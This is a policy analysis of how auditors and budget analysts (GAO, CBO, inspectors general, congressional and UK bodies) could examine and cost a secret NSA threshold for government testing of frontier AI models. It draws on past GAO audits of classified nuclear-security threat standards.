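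Some CBO analysts hold clearances because parts of the defence and intelligence budgets are classified. They can read secret budget material in secure rooms and discuss it with committee staff who are cleared for the same programme. The Budget Act normally requires CBO to let the public copy the data it collects, but the Act exempts national-defence secrets and commercial information that the government received in confidence. CBO must also protect information it gets from another agency as strictly as that agency does.

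This can affect the published number as well as the supporting data. Suppose, using invented figures, that CBO estimated reviews would cost the government $20 million a year, and a reader knew from another source that each one cost about $2 million. The reader could work out that CBO expected about ten reviews a year. If the NSA had classified that forecast, CBO might have to publish a vaguer total than the one it calculated.

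### Inspectors general and the intelligence committees

Inspectors general have the widest access on paper. The Inspector General Act entitles each of them to all records available to their own department or agency, regardless of other laws, unless a statute expressly limits an inspector general's access. The NSA, the Pentagon, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security each have their own inspector general. Inspectors general can also subpoena documents from companies, so one of them could obtain a developer's own record of a disputed test without first finding a right of access in some other law or contract, as GAO must.

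Inspectors general are vulnerable because they work inside the departments they audit. The Secretary of Defense can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from carrying out an audit that requires access to intelligence matters if he judges this necessary for national security, but he must explain the decision to congressional committees. The heads of the Treasury and Homeland Security have similar powers, so each of the three departments responsible for the AI test could block its own auditor. A President can also dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump removed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's.

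The National Security Act requires the President to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and agency heads must supply material on those activities when either committee asks. An agency can narrow or delay its answer by citing the Act's allowance for protecting sensitive sources and methods. Committee members don't need security clearances, but their staff do. The committees can also issue subpoenas and put pressure on the NSA's budget, which no audit agency can do.

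An administration would find it hard to use the intelligence label to keep the benchmarking process from both GAO and the intelligence committees. Calling the process foreign intelligence to prevent a GAO lawsuit would strengthen the committees' right to hear about it. If the administration called it ordinary cybersecurity instead, GAO could argue that the intelligence exceptions did not apply. Committee access would be less useful for an audit, because a committee has few staff who could examine attack logs or judge whether ten attempts per task were enough. It would probably need GAO's specialists or outside experts to do that work.

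Committees also face resistance in practice. In October 2025 the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, required most of its offices, though not the inspector general, to conduct nearly all their dealings with Congress through one official, according to CBS News' *Hegseth limits Pentagon officials' interactions with Congress*. In November 2026 the White House counsel told all agencies to get approval before their staff agreed to testify. Under both chambers' procedures, a committee that gets classified records must vote before releasing them, and if the President objects, the full chamber decides.

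### The British arrangement

Britain divides the work of auditing secret programmes more neatly, though it has no equivalent of the NSA's designation. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits central government for Parliament, has a statutory right to the documents it reasonably requires from departments. The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the NAO could examine what the institute's tests cost, whether the programme is good value and how well the tests are run, including whether testers followed their procedure. But the National Audit Act 1983 does not entitle the NAO to question the merits of policy objectives, so it would have to be careful about criticising the level of risk ministers had chosen to accept.

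The NAO also audits the intelligence agencies' accounts. The government doesn't publish the full accounts, but the chair of the Commons Public Accounts Committee sees them on Parliament's behalf. Questions about the agencies' policy and operations go to the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both Houses. If GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, set a secret threshold, this committee would be the natural body to ask how. A minister can veto the disclosure of sensitive information to the committee on national-security grounds, and it does not normally inquire into operations still under way. Before it publishes a report, the Prime Minister can require it to remove material that would harm the agencies' work.

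Neither British body is clearly better placed than GAO to judge adequacy. The NAO has the auditors, but its mandate on policy is limited. The committee can discuss policy but has a small staff.

### Does the contractor order reach GAO and CBO?

On 20 November 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14438, *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (White House, 2026). Contractors and subcontractors must immediately notify the White House and their contracting agency of any "congressional request" about their communications or work with the executive branch. They must also obey instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers protected by executive privilege. The order covers tens of thousands of businesses, according to AP's *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). In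 July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI developers, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

A developer could reasonably regard a government test of its model as a communication with the executive branch. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) warns that the order could apply to any company with a federal contract, even if the request is unrelated to that contract. It remains unsettled whether a letter from GAO or CBO counts as a congressional request. The National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) points out that the order contains no definitions. MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions* reports that lawyers at Arnold & Porter have raised the question about GAO but could not answer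 it.

Both agencies belong to the legislative branch, and GAO does much of its work at committees' request, which supports reading the order broadly. But GAO has its own statutory right to information and its own duty of confidentiality, and the order's stated focus is disclosures to Congress. The White House budget office must issue guidance that could settle the question, but Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026) notes that the office has no deadline for doing so. Until it does, a cautious contractor would probably report a GAO letter, because agencies must consider cancelling the contracts of companies that don't comply or barring those companies from new ones.

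Even on the broad reading, the order does not forbid contractors from answering. A developer's estimate of what a month's delay costs it is not a communication with the White House, so the developer could share it after giving notice. The administration could more easily claim privilege over the framework's text and the government's messages about trusted partners. Mayer Brown describes an August 2026 Justice Department opinion that extends executive privilege to some communications with "private advisers". The administration might apply that theory to the companies that commented on the draft framework, though commentators dispute the theory's legal basis.

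Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026) concludes that an instruction to withhold information under the order does not displace Congress's subpoena or contempt powers. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law specialist at George Washington University, calls the order "clearly unconstitutional" in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. But a court victory over subpoenas would do little for CBO, which has no subpoena power, or for GAO in the many cases where it has no right to a developer's records, because both would still rely on voluntary answers. A developer that gains nothing by answering, and might lose a contract, has good reason to wait for White House instructions, and the order sets no time limit for giving them.

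| Body | Right of access | Main limit | Who may read the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Agency records by statute; company records only where a law or agreement gives access | Cannot sue over designated foreign-intelligence records; intelligence agencies resist | Congress; the public, after removal of classified material |
| CBO | Data from executive agencies | No subpoena or lawsuit; no right to company data | The public, but cleared congressional readers only for classified details |
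| Inspectors general | All records of their own department or agency; subpoenas for company documents | Department heads can block some national-security audits; the President can dismiss them | The department and Congress; the public, after removal of classified material |
| Congressional intelligence committees | Information on intelligence activities; subpoenas | Agencies can invoke sources and methods; few technical staff | Members and cleared staff, unless the chamber's procedures allow release |
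| UK National Audit Office | Documents it reasonably requires from departments | May not question the merits of policy objectives | Parliament and the public; a committee chair for the full intelligence accounts |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Information from the intelligence agencies | Ministers can veto disclosure; limits on current operations | The Prime Minister first, then Parliament and the public with passages removed |

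## Cost estimates made when the rule or the threat is undisclosed

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) published 779 cost estimates in 2025 (Congressional Budget Office, 2026), and it has established methods for estimating costs when information is missing. Usually it borrows figures from a similar programme. If a programme has no public plan, it may price a plausible design. These methods work well when a threat is secret but less well when a threshold is, because the threshold determines how many companies must comply.

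### When anyone has to make an estimate

The law requires the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee of either chamber approves. Each estimate compares the bill with what would happen under current law and gives one figure, generally from the middle of the likely outcomes, according to CBO's *CBO Explains Common Sources of Uncertainty in Cost Estimates for Legislation* (2025). CBO had no duty to estimate the cost of Executive Order 14409 because an executive order isn't a bill, but it can study an order if a member of Congress asks. In May 2026 it published a report on the missile-defence system that President Trump had ordered. Senator Jeff Merkley had requested that report, according to his office's *CBO Tells Merkley*. CBO does not appear to have published anything similar on the AI order.

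The order provides no basis for estimating costs. The only expense its Federal Register text assigns is the cost of publishing the order, which the Department of War must pay.

Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995, CBO must also report whether a bill imposes a legal duty on private parties, called a private-sector mandate, and whether the mandate would cost them more than a statutory amount in any of the first five years. The amount rises with inflation and is $214 million in 2026. A bill's opponents can quote an official finding that it exceeds this amount, but the finding doesn't block a bill that burdens only private companies.

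A voluntary framework imposes no duty on developers, so it would not be a mandate even if Congress enacted it word for word. Developers would still have costs, however. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes "mandatory implications" in the voluntary framework, and a developer that feels it has no real choice will spend as much on a review as a developer compelled by law. The official count of mandate costs would still be zero under the voluntary framework.

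The executive branch has its own form of cost estimate, the regulatory impact analysis. Executive Order 12866 of 1993 requires agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations before issuing them. This requirement doesn't seem to apply to Order 14409. The 1993 order covers agencies' regulations, not the President's own orders, and it defines a regulation as a statement that the agency intends to have the force of law. A voluntary framework doesn't have that force. The 1993 order also exempts most rules about military functions, so the NSA might be exempt even if the framework became binding.

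In 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), one of the bodies now responsible for the AI test, proposed a binding rule requiring critical infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents. Inside Cybersecurity's *CISA considers alternatives to proposed mandatory incident reporting rule* (2024) quotes the agency's preliminary impact analysis, which estimated compliance costs for 316,244 covered entities. CISA could count them because its proposed rule publicly defined who was covered, and anyone could dispute the count by applying the same criteria. Nobody outside the government can count covered frontier models this way, because the criteria are secret.

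### Two estimates that didn't need the threat

On 28 May 2026, five days before Trump signed the order, CBO published its cost estimate for *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would have federal agencies identify foreign entities that illicitly access the technical characteristics of American AI models to copy them or improve their own. The Commerce Department would warn the models' owners, and the foreign entities would face export controls and sanctions. Intelligence agencies tend not to disclose facts such as how often this theft happens and who is behind it.

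The estimate contains no figure for any of this. CBO instead based it on federal programmes that already share threat information with outside organisations. It judged that running the online platforms and writing the required reports would add enough work for five full-time employees. It put their pay and operating expenses at $7 million a year from 2027 to 2031, or $35 million in all, with almost nothing in 2026.

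That comes to $1.4 million per employee per year. In a 2022 estimate, discussed below, CBO allowed only about $200,000 a year for the pay and expenses of each new security officer in the intelligence agencies. At that rate, five people would cost $1 million a year. The other $6 million probably pays for the platforms, though CBO gives no breakdown. The number of staff is therefore a poor guide to the total, and the $1.4 million figure shouldn't be used to estimate the cost of testing AI models, which needs different equipment.

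The extent of the theft would matter more for the private-sector mandate. American companies would have to watch for dealings with the newly sanctioned entities, block their assets and give up some business that is now lawful. CBO counted the lost income or profit as the cost. It expected the bill to affect "a small number of people or entities," without saying how many, and concluded that the cost would fall well below $214 million. That conclusion could be wrong if the government found hundreds of foreign companies copying American models and some of them were large customers of American firms, but a reader can't tell how many companies it would take.

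CBO had used the same approach in October 2025 for *H.R. 1736, Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025). The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence, to report to Congress every year on terrorists' use of generative AI. Such a report could draw on very sensitive intelligence, but it costs about as much to write as any other annual report. Based on "similar activities", CBO estimated that the bill would cost less than $500,000 over five years. It found no mandate, since the bill placed no requirements on private companies. An earlier bill on reporting AI incidents, *H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024), had an estimated cost of $3 million over five years.

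In each of these cases, CBO could tell from the text of the bill roughly what officials would have to do. The government could keep its view of the threat secret without affecting the estimate much. The cost question is separate from the adequacy question, so an estimate of $35 million is no evidence that the bill would reduce theft.

H.R. 1736 also shows how a costly programme can get a very low estimate when a bill adds little to existing spending. The bill would require the department to review and circulate information from regional intelligence centres, but the department already does this, so CBO treated the extra cost as insignificant. CBO might treat a bill that wrote the NSA's testing into law in much the same way, since the NSA already has to run the tests under the order. An estimate close to zero would therefore not show what the tests cost.

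### Classified programmes drop out of the estimate

CBO's rule is not to estimate the cost of secret programmes in intelligence bills. Its estimate for *S. 4503, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023* (2022) covers only the unclassified parts of the bill, and leaves out some public provisions because they concerned classified programmes. CBO repeated the rule in *H.R. 3932* (2023), its estimate for the next intelligence bill.

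The unclassified provisions of a bill may be the easy part to estimate. CBO estimated that those in S. 4503 would cost $741 million over five years, but $613 million of this was for an account whose budget the bill specified, so CBO only had to predict how quickly the agencies would spend it. CBO did more work on smaller items. For example, it used information from the Defense Department to estimate that a secure system for reports of unidentified aerial and undersea phenomena would cost $30 million.

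Congress accepts cost estimates that leave out classified operations. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) called it "impractical" to include an estimate of the bill's costs because the operations were classified. On 20 May 2026, the day it voted to report the bill, the committee asked the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to estimate only the unclassified provisions. CBO states plainly that its figure doesn't cover the whole bill, but a reader who missed this would be badly misled about the total cost.

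If Congress authorised the benchmarking process in the classified annex to an intelligence bill, CBO would probably not publish a cost estimate. It would be more likely to publish one for an ordinary bill, but the provisions on the NSA's tests would still concern a classified programme. CBO might then estimate the cost of the work at the Treasury and CISA but not at the NSA, whose work could be the most expensive part.

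Private costs can sometimes be estimated even when information on the government's side is secret. S. 4503 would have imposed a private-sector mandate by voiding parts of nondisclosure agreements that stopped people from reporting the unidentified phenomena to a Pentagon office. Companies would have lost damages they could otherwise have claimed. CBO could assess this cost without knowing what the reports contained. Because the office received few reports a year, CBO concluded that the cost would be below the statutory amount, then $184 million.

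CBO might not compare the cost of a bill on AI reviews with $214 million. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act does not apply to provisions that are "necessary for the national security", and a sponsor could argue that a mandatory NSA review qualifies. CBO did not apply this exclusion to H.R. 8283, although that bill was about foreign theft of American technology, so a security purpose alone doesn't seem to be enough.

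### Golden Dome and the invented design

CBO can also price a programme it knows little about by inventing a version of it. The best-known recent example is the missile-defence report that Merkley requested. In January 2025, Trump ordered the Pentagon to build a national shield, now called Golden Dome. The Pentagon has released five years of funding plans but not the number or types of weapons it intends to deploy. Without those details, the long-term cost of the real system was "impossible to estimate", according to the summary reproduced in Criminal Law Library Blog's *CBO* (2026).

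Instead, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) read the executive order, listed the components it called for and designed a system around them. CBO also chose the threat. *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026) quotes David Mosher, who directs CBO's national security analysis, as saying in August that CBO sized the system for "a sort of plausible, relatively large attack from North Korea", or a modest one from Russia or China. The design had four layers of interceptors, including 7,800 satellites meant to stop up to ten long-range missiles launched at nearly the same time. CBO estimated the total cost at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

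Most of that figure comes from a few assumptions. CBO assumed that each satellite would cost $22 million and last five years. One full set would cost about $172 billion, and the four sets needed for 20 years would cost about $686 billion. That is nearly all of the $743 billion CBO estimated for the space layer, which made up about 60 percent of the total. If the real system had half as many satellites, the total would fall by several hundred billion dollars.

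The Pentagon rejected the result. Its own figure was $185 billion over ten years, but the two figures are hard to compare because they cover different periods. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said that CBO had assumed old technology and a different kind of defence. Defence Industry Europe's *Pentagon rejects CBO’s $1.2 trillion Golden Dome estimate* reports that he also said CBO had not consulted his office. Mosher said that CBO had asked for briefings but hadn't been able to meet programme officials. Both statements could be true if Guetlein didn't count an unsuccessful request for a meeting as consultation. Defense One (2026) had asked CBO in May whether it had approached Guetlein or his office, and CBO declined to comment. The same article reports that Guetlein said so little in public because of the threat from foreign intelligence.

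Neither side could settle the argument in public. Guetlein could say that the design was wrong but not what the right one was, and Mosher admitted that he knew "nothing about what they're actually building except what I read in publications". On technology, Mosher answered that CBO used existing systems because their costs are known. He thought that some newer technology, such as lasers in space, would not be ready soon enough to matter.

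The report carefully described its system as notional, but the headline of Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026) presented the figure as the cost of Trump's shield, as did Merkley's press release. A CBO report on a notional AI threshold would have the same problem. If CBO assumed that a review would cover every major release from the five largest developers, news reports might well present the result as the cost of the NSA's actual rule.

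CBO doesn't always invent a design. *Costs of Implementing Recommendations of the 2019 Missile Defense Review* considers five studies that might lead to new weapons or sensors. For three of them, including defences against hypersonic missiles, CBO had too little detail to estimate the full cost of development. For the other two, it used earlier technical analyses to give illustrative figures. A cost estimate for AI audits could be similarly uneven, with a firm figure for the staff who handle submissions, an illustrative one for computing and none for the number of models.

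### When CBO says that it cannot tell

CBO sometimes declines to say whether a mandate would exceed the statutory amount. The 1995 Act allows this if the director finds that a reasonable estimate isn't feasible, but CBO must report that finding and give its reasons.

The closest precedents for a secret AI threshold are about twenty years old and concern nuclear power plants. H.R. 2983, a bill before the House in 2001, would have imposed new duties on private nuclear facilities. The cost depended largely on what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, would later require. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) wrote that it "cannot determine" whether the total would exceed the applicable threshold, then $113 million. CBO reached the same conclusion about new security procedures in its estimates for S. 1043 and S. 156. It could still estimate some government figures, such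 as less than $500,000 a year in extra revenue from penalties and taxes under S. 1043.

These bills are especially similar to an AI threshold because one of the NRC's tasks involved a "design basis threat", the description of attackers that a nuclear plant must be able to defeat. *Senate Report 108-218* describes a nuclear security bill that defined this threat. The more attackers the description includes, the more guards a plant has to hire. The government keeps much of the description secret, as it does with the AI threshold.

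However, CBO's stated reason was that the NRC had not yet made its decisions. A threshold that the NSA has already set is different, because the information exists and a cleared analyst could in principle see it. If the NSA refuses access, the effect on the estimate may be the same. In its estimate for S. 1043, CBO referred to NRC actions "for which information currently is not available", which would also describe a withheld threshold.

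CBO sometimes estimates a bill's cost even when the bill leaves the details to a later rule. *H.R. 1160* (2023) would have required operators of critical electric infrastructure to report cyber incidents to the Department of Energy, and later regulations would have defined both the operators and the reports. CBO estimated the federal cost at $1 million and described the new duty as an incremental expansion of existing reporting. For H.R. 1, a large homeland-security bill of 2007, CBO found that the private-sector mandates would exceed the statutory threshold, then $131 million.

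The statutory test is easier than a full estimate because CBO only has to know whether the cost will exceed one figure. The missing details don't matter if every plausible cost is far below $214 million, as CBO thought for H.R. 8283, or far above it. The nuclear bills were harder because nobody could rule out either result.

CBO does not appear to have published an estimate for any AI bill with a classified capability threshold, and few such bills exist. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the House Science Committee had approved eleven AI bills in July and that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. CBO must estimate the cost of bills that the committee approves. However, the package's safety duties based on what a system can do are in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was still waiting for a hearing in a different committee in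 September, so CBO had no duty to score it. The nuclear estimates and CBO's published methods are therefore the best available guide to what CBO would do.

### A mandatory 30-day review, with invented figures

Suppose Congress made the review compulsory, so that no developer could release a covered model until the government had examined it for 30 days. The NSA would still set the threshold in secret. The figures below are invented, except for the statutory amount.

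For each covered release, the developer spends $2 million on compliance, which pays for legal advice, secure computers and staff to deal with the testers. The developer also loses a month of sales from the new model. If the company earns $5 billion a year and 5 percent of that depends on the new model, a 30-day delay costs 30/365 of $250 million, or about $20.5 million. The total is about $22.5 million per covered release.

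The mandate's annual cost is then $22.5 million × *n*, where *n* is the number of covered releases that year. Nine releases cost about $203 million and ten cost about $225 million. The statutory amount is $214 million, so CBO's finding depends on whether the secret threshold covers nine releases or ten.

Besides the secret cutoff, *n* depends on whether an updated version of a model needs a new review, which the order doesn't specify. The "state-of-the-art" requirement that Axios reported could keep *n* fairly steady as models improve, while a fixed cutoff would cover more of them each year. Suppose the cutoff covers six releases in the first year and the number grows by 20 percent annually. Ignoring inflation, the cost passes $214 million in the fourth year, when *n* is a little above ten. Because the Act's test applies to each of the first five years, CBO would have to report that the mandate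 exceeds that amount, even though the cost starts at $135 million.

The cost per release is also uncertain, and the delay accounts for about nine-tenths of it. In its estimate for H.R. 8283, CBO counted lost income or profit. If it counted only profit here, and the developer kept 40 cents of each dollar of sales, a release would cost $10.2 million, and the mandate could cover up to 20 releases a year and stay under the amount. If the government's 30 days ran alongside tests that the developer would have done anyway, there would be no delay, and more than 100 releases would fit under the amount at the remaining cost of $2 million each. A developer that already submits its models voluntarily might have few new costs under a compulsory rule. If six of ten covered releases would have gone to the government anyway, CBO might count only the other four, at about $90 million.

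An analyst could narrow some of these uncertainties without secret information by asking developers about their release schedules and profit margins. Developers don't have to answer, and some may exaggerate the cost of a delay, but their answers can be compared with each other and with company accounts. The number of models the rule covers is harder to estimate, because the developers don't know it either.

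The mandate figure would also leave out costs to people who never deal with the NSA. If a hospital has to wait another month for a model that finds flaws in its software, the figure would exclude the cost of that delay because the bill imposes no duty on the hospital. A full cost estimate would have to add it separately.

### Ranges and conditional estimates

Some of the methods that CBO's primer describes for dealing with uncertain numbers would suit *n*. In 2012 the Supreme Court made it optional for states to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. CBO then estimated what share of the affected population lived in states that would expand it fully, partly or not at all, without trying to predict each state's decision. An analyst could treat the AI threshold in the same way, by giving probabilities to a strict, an intermediate and a lax cutoff, without predicting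 what would happen to any particular model.

To estimate the cost of a fund for cleaning up chemical spills, CBO multiplied about 80 incidents a year by an average cost of $230,000, which gives $18.4 million a year. CBO had the Transportation Department's records of past spills. The equivalent here would be a record of past designations, which the government has not published.

Suppose CBO settled on the following chances for the number of covered releases in a year. These are also invented.

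| Covered releases | Chance | Cost at $22.5 million each | Compared with $214 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | $113 million | Under |
| 8 | 35% | $180 million | Under |
| 12 | 25% | $271 million | Over |
| 18 | 15% | $406 million | Over |

The median is eight releases, which would cost $180 million and put the mandate under the amount, but there is a 40 percent chance that the cost will be over it. The average is 9.75 releases, or about $220 million, which is also over. CBO could publish either estimate in good faith, but they lead to opposite conclusions, and a committee given only one would not know that.

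CBO would be more candid if it reported a cost between $113 million and $406 million and said that it cannot determine whether the mandate exceeds $214 million. The committee would then know how much is at stake, although a range can become too wide to be much use. For Golden Dome, the American Enterprise Institute projected costs from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

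A conditional estimate would be more useful still. CBO could write that each covered release would cost about $22.5 million, and that the mandate would exceed the statutory amount if ten or more releases met the threshold in any of the first five years. Analysts could prepare this estimate without a security clearance, and developers could dispute the unit cost. Committee members with access to the NSA's forecast could fill in the number of covered releases. If the NSA withheld its forecast even from the committee, members would at least know to ask how many covered releases the agency expected each year.

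CBO could also ask the NSA a narrower question, whether it expects to designate ten or more releases in any of the next five years. The agency could answer yes or no without revealing the cutoff or naming a model. But if CBO published a finding of "under the threshold" alongside the unit cost, readers could infer that the NSA expected at most nine designations a year. A developer that knew roughly how its model ranked among its rivals' could then guess whether it would be designated. The NSA might accept that disclosure in exchange for a usable estimate, or it might insist that CBO publish only the conditional version.

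## Past audits of security programmes with secret criteria

The Congressional Budget Office could not estimate the cost of the nuclear security bills because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had not yet decided how strong an attack a power plant would have to withstand. The Government Accountability Office, which had access to the secret documents, later audited that decision and a similar one at the Energy Department. Each agency's "design basis threat" sets out how many attackers a site must be ready for and what weapons and tactics they might use. That number works much like the cutoff in an AI test, since a site must be able to hold off that many attackers but need not prepare for more.

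GAO has also audited the Homeland Security Department's scoring of chemical plants and its system for matching airline passengers against terrorist watch lists. GAO published reports on all four programmes, so outsiders can see what the auditors established and how much of it they were allowed to disclose.

### The "funding basis threat"

The Energy Department's sites hold nuclear weapons, or the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that go into them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials realised their 1999 threat description was obsolete, but they did not replace it until May 2003. For GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2004), auditors visited nine sites and the office that moves weapons and material between them. They read earlier threat descriptions, four drafts of the new one and the final version. They also read the Postulated Threat, the intelligence agencies' estimate of who might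 attack such a site.

The most important finding, from comparing the last two documents, was that in 2003 the department chose a smaller number of attackers for most sites than the intelligence estimate gave. In 1999 it had adopted the estimated number exactly. Only sites and operations that handled complete weapons had to prepare for a force near the bottom of the intelligence agencies' range. The others had to prepare for about as many attackers as in the early 1980s.

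Department officials gave GAO three reasons. They believed that the intelligence estimate applied only to sites with finished weapons, but GAO pointed out that it also covered the material. They argued that the estimate described the worst case anywhere in the world over ten years, while they were planning for five years inside the United States, where terrorists would find it harder to operate. GAO replied that the latest estimate no longer distinguished between threats at home and abroad, but did not directly address the shorter period. Finally, the officials described the estimate as a guide they did not have to follow rigidly. The estimate supported this view, and GAO answered only that the department had traditionally followed it.

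GAO showed that the department had departed from its usual basis and that some of the reasons were weak, but it did not prove that the department's number was too low. Its case was stronger for sites where intruders might be able to set off a nuclear explosion using material they found there. The department let some of these sites prepare for the smaller force, although its own oversight office argued that the worst outcome would be the same as at a weapons site.

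Officials at all levels told the auditors that money had strongly influenced the decision. Some called the result the "funding basis threat", meaning the largest threat the department could afford to defend against. An auditor of the NSA's cutoff might check for similar budget pressure, because an agency that can test only ten models a year has a reason to choose a cutoff that only ten models will exceed.

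The public report does not give the number of attackers. It describes the department's number as "significantly smaller" than the intelligence estimate for most sites, which could mean two-thirds of it or one-third. Congress and the public still learned that the department's number was lower than the intelligence agencies advised, at which kinds of site, and why.

### A year without the drafts

From May 2002 to May 2003, the Energy Department refused to show GAO the drafts. GAO does not give the department's reason. Secrecy alone probably does not explain the refusal, because GAO got the drafts in the same month that the Deputy Secretary signed the final version, and they were no less sensitive then than a month earlier. Officials probably wanted to finish arguing about the number before outsiders could comment on it.

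The refusal delayed the audit but did not stop it. GAO testified in June 2003, a month after it got access, and published its full report in April 2004, more than two years after starting work. Because of the delay, GAO lost the chance to tell Congress about the shrinking threat while the department could still easily have changed its mind. The department also withheld its preliminary cost estimates because they were not yet official.

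In the NRC audit, GAO faced a narrower obstacle. The NRC had blacked out passages in its files that contained other agencies' classified information. GAO picked the passages it wanted, the NRC asked each agency for permission, and all but one agreed. If GAO asked the Treasury or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for records of the AI test, it would probably face the same procedure, with the NSA deciding whether GAO could see the most important passages.

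### Did the nuclear industry shape the threat?

The NRC regulates commercial nuclear power plants, of which there were 103 at 65 sites at the time of GAO's audit. It publishes a general description of its design basis threat, which includes an attack by "several" well-trained people with hand-carried weapons, but gives the details only to those who need them. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) compared four versions of the detailed text: the old threat, the draft that NRC staff sent to the industry and others in January 2003, the staff's final proposal that April, and the version that the commissioners approved the same month. GAO's auditors also read the industry's written comments and the commissioners' voting record, and interviewed three of the four commissioners who had taken part.

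This let them follow each element through the process. The industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, had three main objections to the January draft.

| Element | Industry's objection | Staff's final proposal | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | Unlikely to be so large; some sites had no room for barriers far enough away | Reduced to the size the industry proposed | Accepted the staff's size |
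| Weapons | Too expensive to defend against, or typical of an enemy state | Several removed; one that the industry opposed kept | Removed two more, including that one |
| Violent insider | No cost-effective defence | Kept | Kept, but plants could reduce the likelihood by vetting and monitoring staff |

NRC officials told GAO that they had made the changes after further analysing intelligence and considering which defences were reasonable. The staff said they had chosen the smaller bomb because terrorists had rarely used larger ones. But GAO found that the staff had made changes the industry recommended "even though the intelligence information had not changed". However, the staff kept the violent insider over the industry's objection, and the commissioners accepted the staff's proposed number of attackers, which was higher than before.

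GAO concluded that the process had created the appearance of industry influence and raised the possibility that the influence was improper. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, went further. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, she called the report "shocking" and said it detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence". GAO's more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the documents show that the staff changed their draft after the industry objected, but not why they changed it.

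GAO also found that the commissioners had never agreed on criteria for their own changes, which made those changes hard to assess. They had removed weapons because they thought a private guard force could not reasonably be expected to face them, or because the weapons suggested an "enemy of the United States", which a 1967 rule says plants do not have to defend against. GAO accepted that commissioners could make such judgments but recommended that they write criteria for them. It also recommended that an office other than the threat analysts' deal with the industry. The NRC replied that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners, who had already explained their reasons in their votes.

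An auditor would have reason to make the same comparison for the American AI framework, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of it. The comparison would work only if officials kept dated drafts of the cutoff and the comments they received between drafts.

Congress had intervened in the nuclear case before GAO reported. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 required the NRC to consider 12 factors in revising the threat (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The changes included attackers working in several teams and arriving by water (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The NRC wrote this version in less detail so that it could publish it and invite comments. Outsiders could then argue about the kinds of attack on the list, but still not about the exact numbers.

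### What it cost to meet the threat

The Nuclear Energy Institute told GAO that plants had spent over $1.2 billion on security improvements between September 2001 and June 2004, or about $18 million per site. CBO had been unable to determine whether the 2001 House bill would cost more than $113 million a year. The plants' spending averaged more than $400 million a year, far above that figure, but the comparison is rough because the spending followed the NRC's own orders rather than the bill, and the total comes from the industry's survey of its members.

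The institute also estimated the cost of defending against individual parts of the threat. Defending against one proposed weapon would have cost $1 million to $7 million per site at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. Defending against the violent insider would have cost $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment and another $5 million a year for staff. The industry had a motive to estimate high because it was arguing against both proposals, but it could make these estimates only because the NRC had shown it the draft. AI developers that do not know the tasks or the cutoff in a government test cannot produce equivalent figures.

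GAO's auditors read the Energy Department's description of the new threat but still could not give the total cost of meeting it, because nobody had a reliable figure. The department had asked for $134 million towards that cost in the 2005 budget, but its officials thought the sites' data were generally poor because most sites had not yet worked out which defences they needed. The estimates also left out the cost of closing unneeded buildings and moving nuclear material, which other budgets covered.

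GAO did better on costs the department had already incurred. Extra security measures introduced after the 2001 attacks were costing each site between $18,000 and nearly $200,000 a week, mostly for guards' overtime. Some sites estimated that a stricter strategy of preventing intruders from ever reaching certain material would cost between $30 million and $200 million per site. GAO could publish these ranges without revealing the number of attackers or naming the sites.

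### Watching the mock attacks

A plant may meet the requirements on paper and still fail to stop an attack, so the NRC sends a trained team to stage mock assaults, usually three over three days. The team is limited to the number of attackers and the weapons in the design basis threat. GAO observed three of these inspections at two sites, visited four other plants and read a sample of inspection reports. By November 2005 the NRC had inspected 20 of the 65 sites against the new threat, and GAO thought it too early to conclude that every site could defend against it.

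At one plant, attackers got inside the protected area in all three exercises and reached their targets in two. The laser equipment both sides used to simulate gunfire had not worked properly, so nobody could be sure whether the guards would have shot the attackers first. The NRC ordered a second inspection, which the plant passed after spending another $37 million on security in six months.

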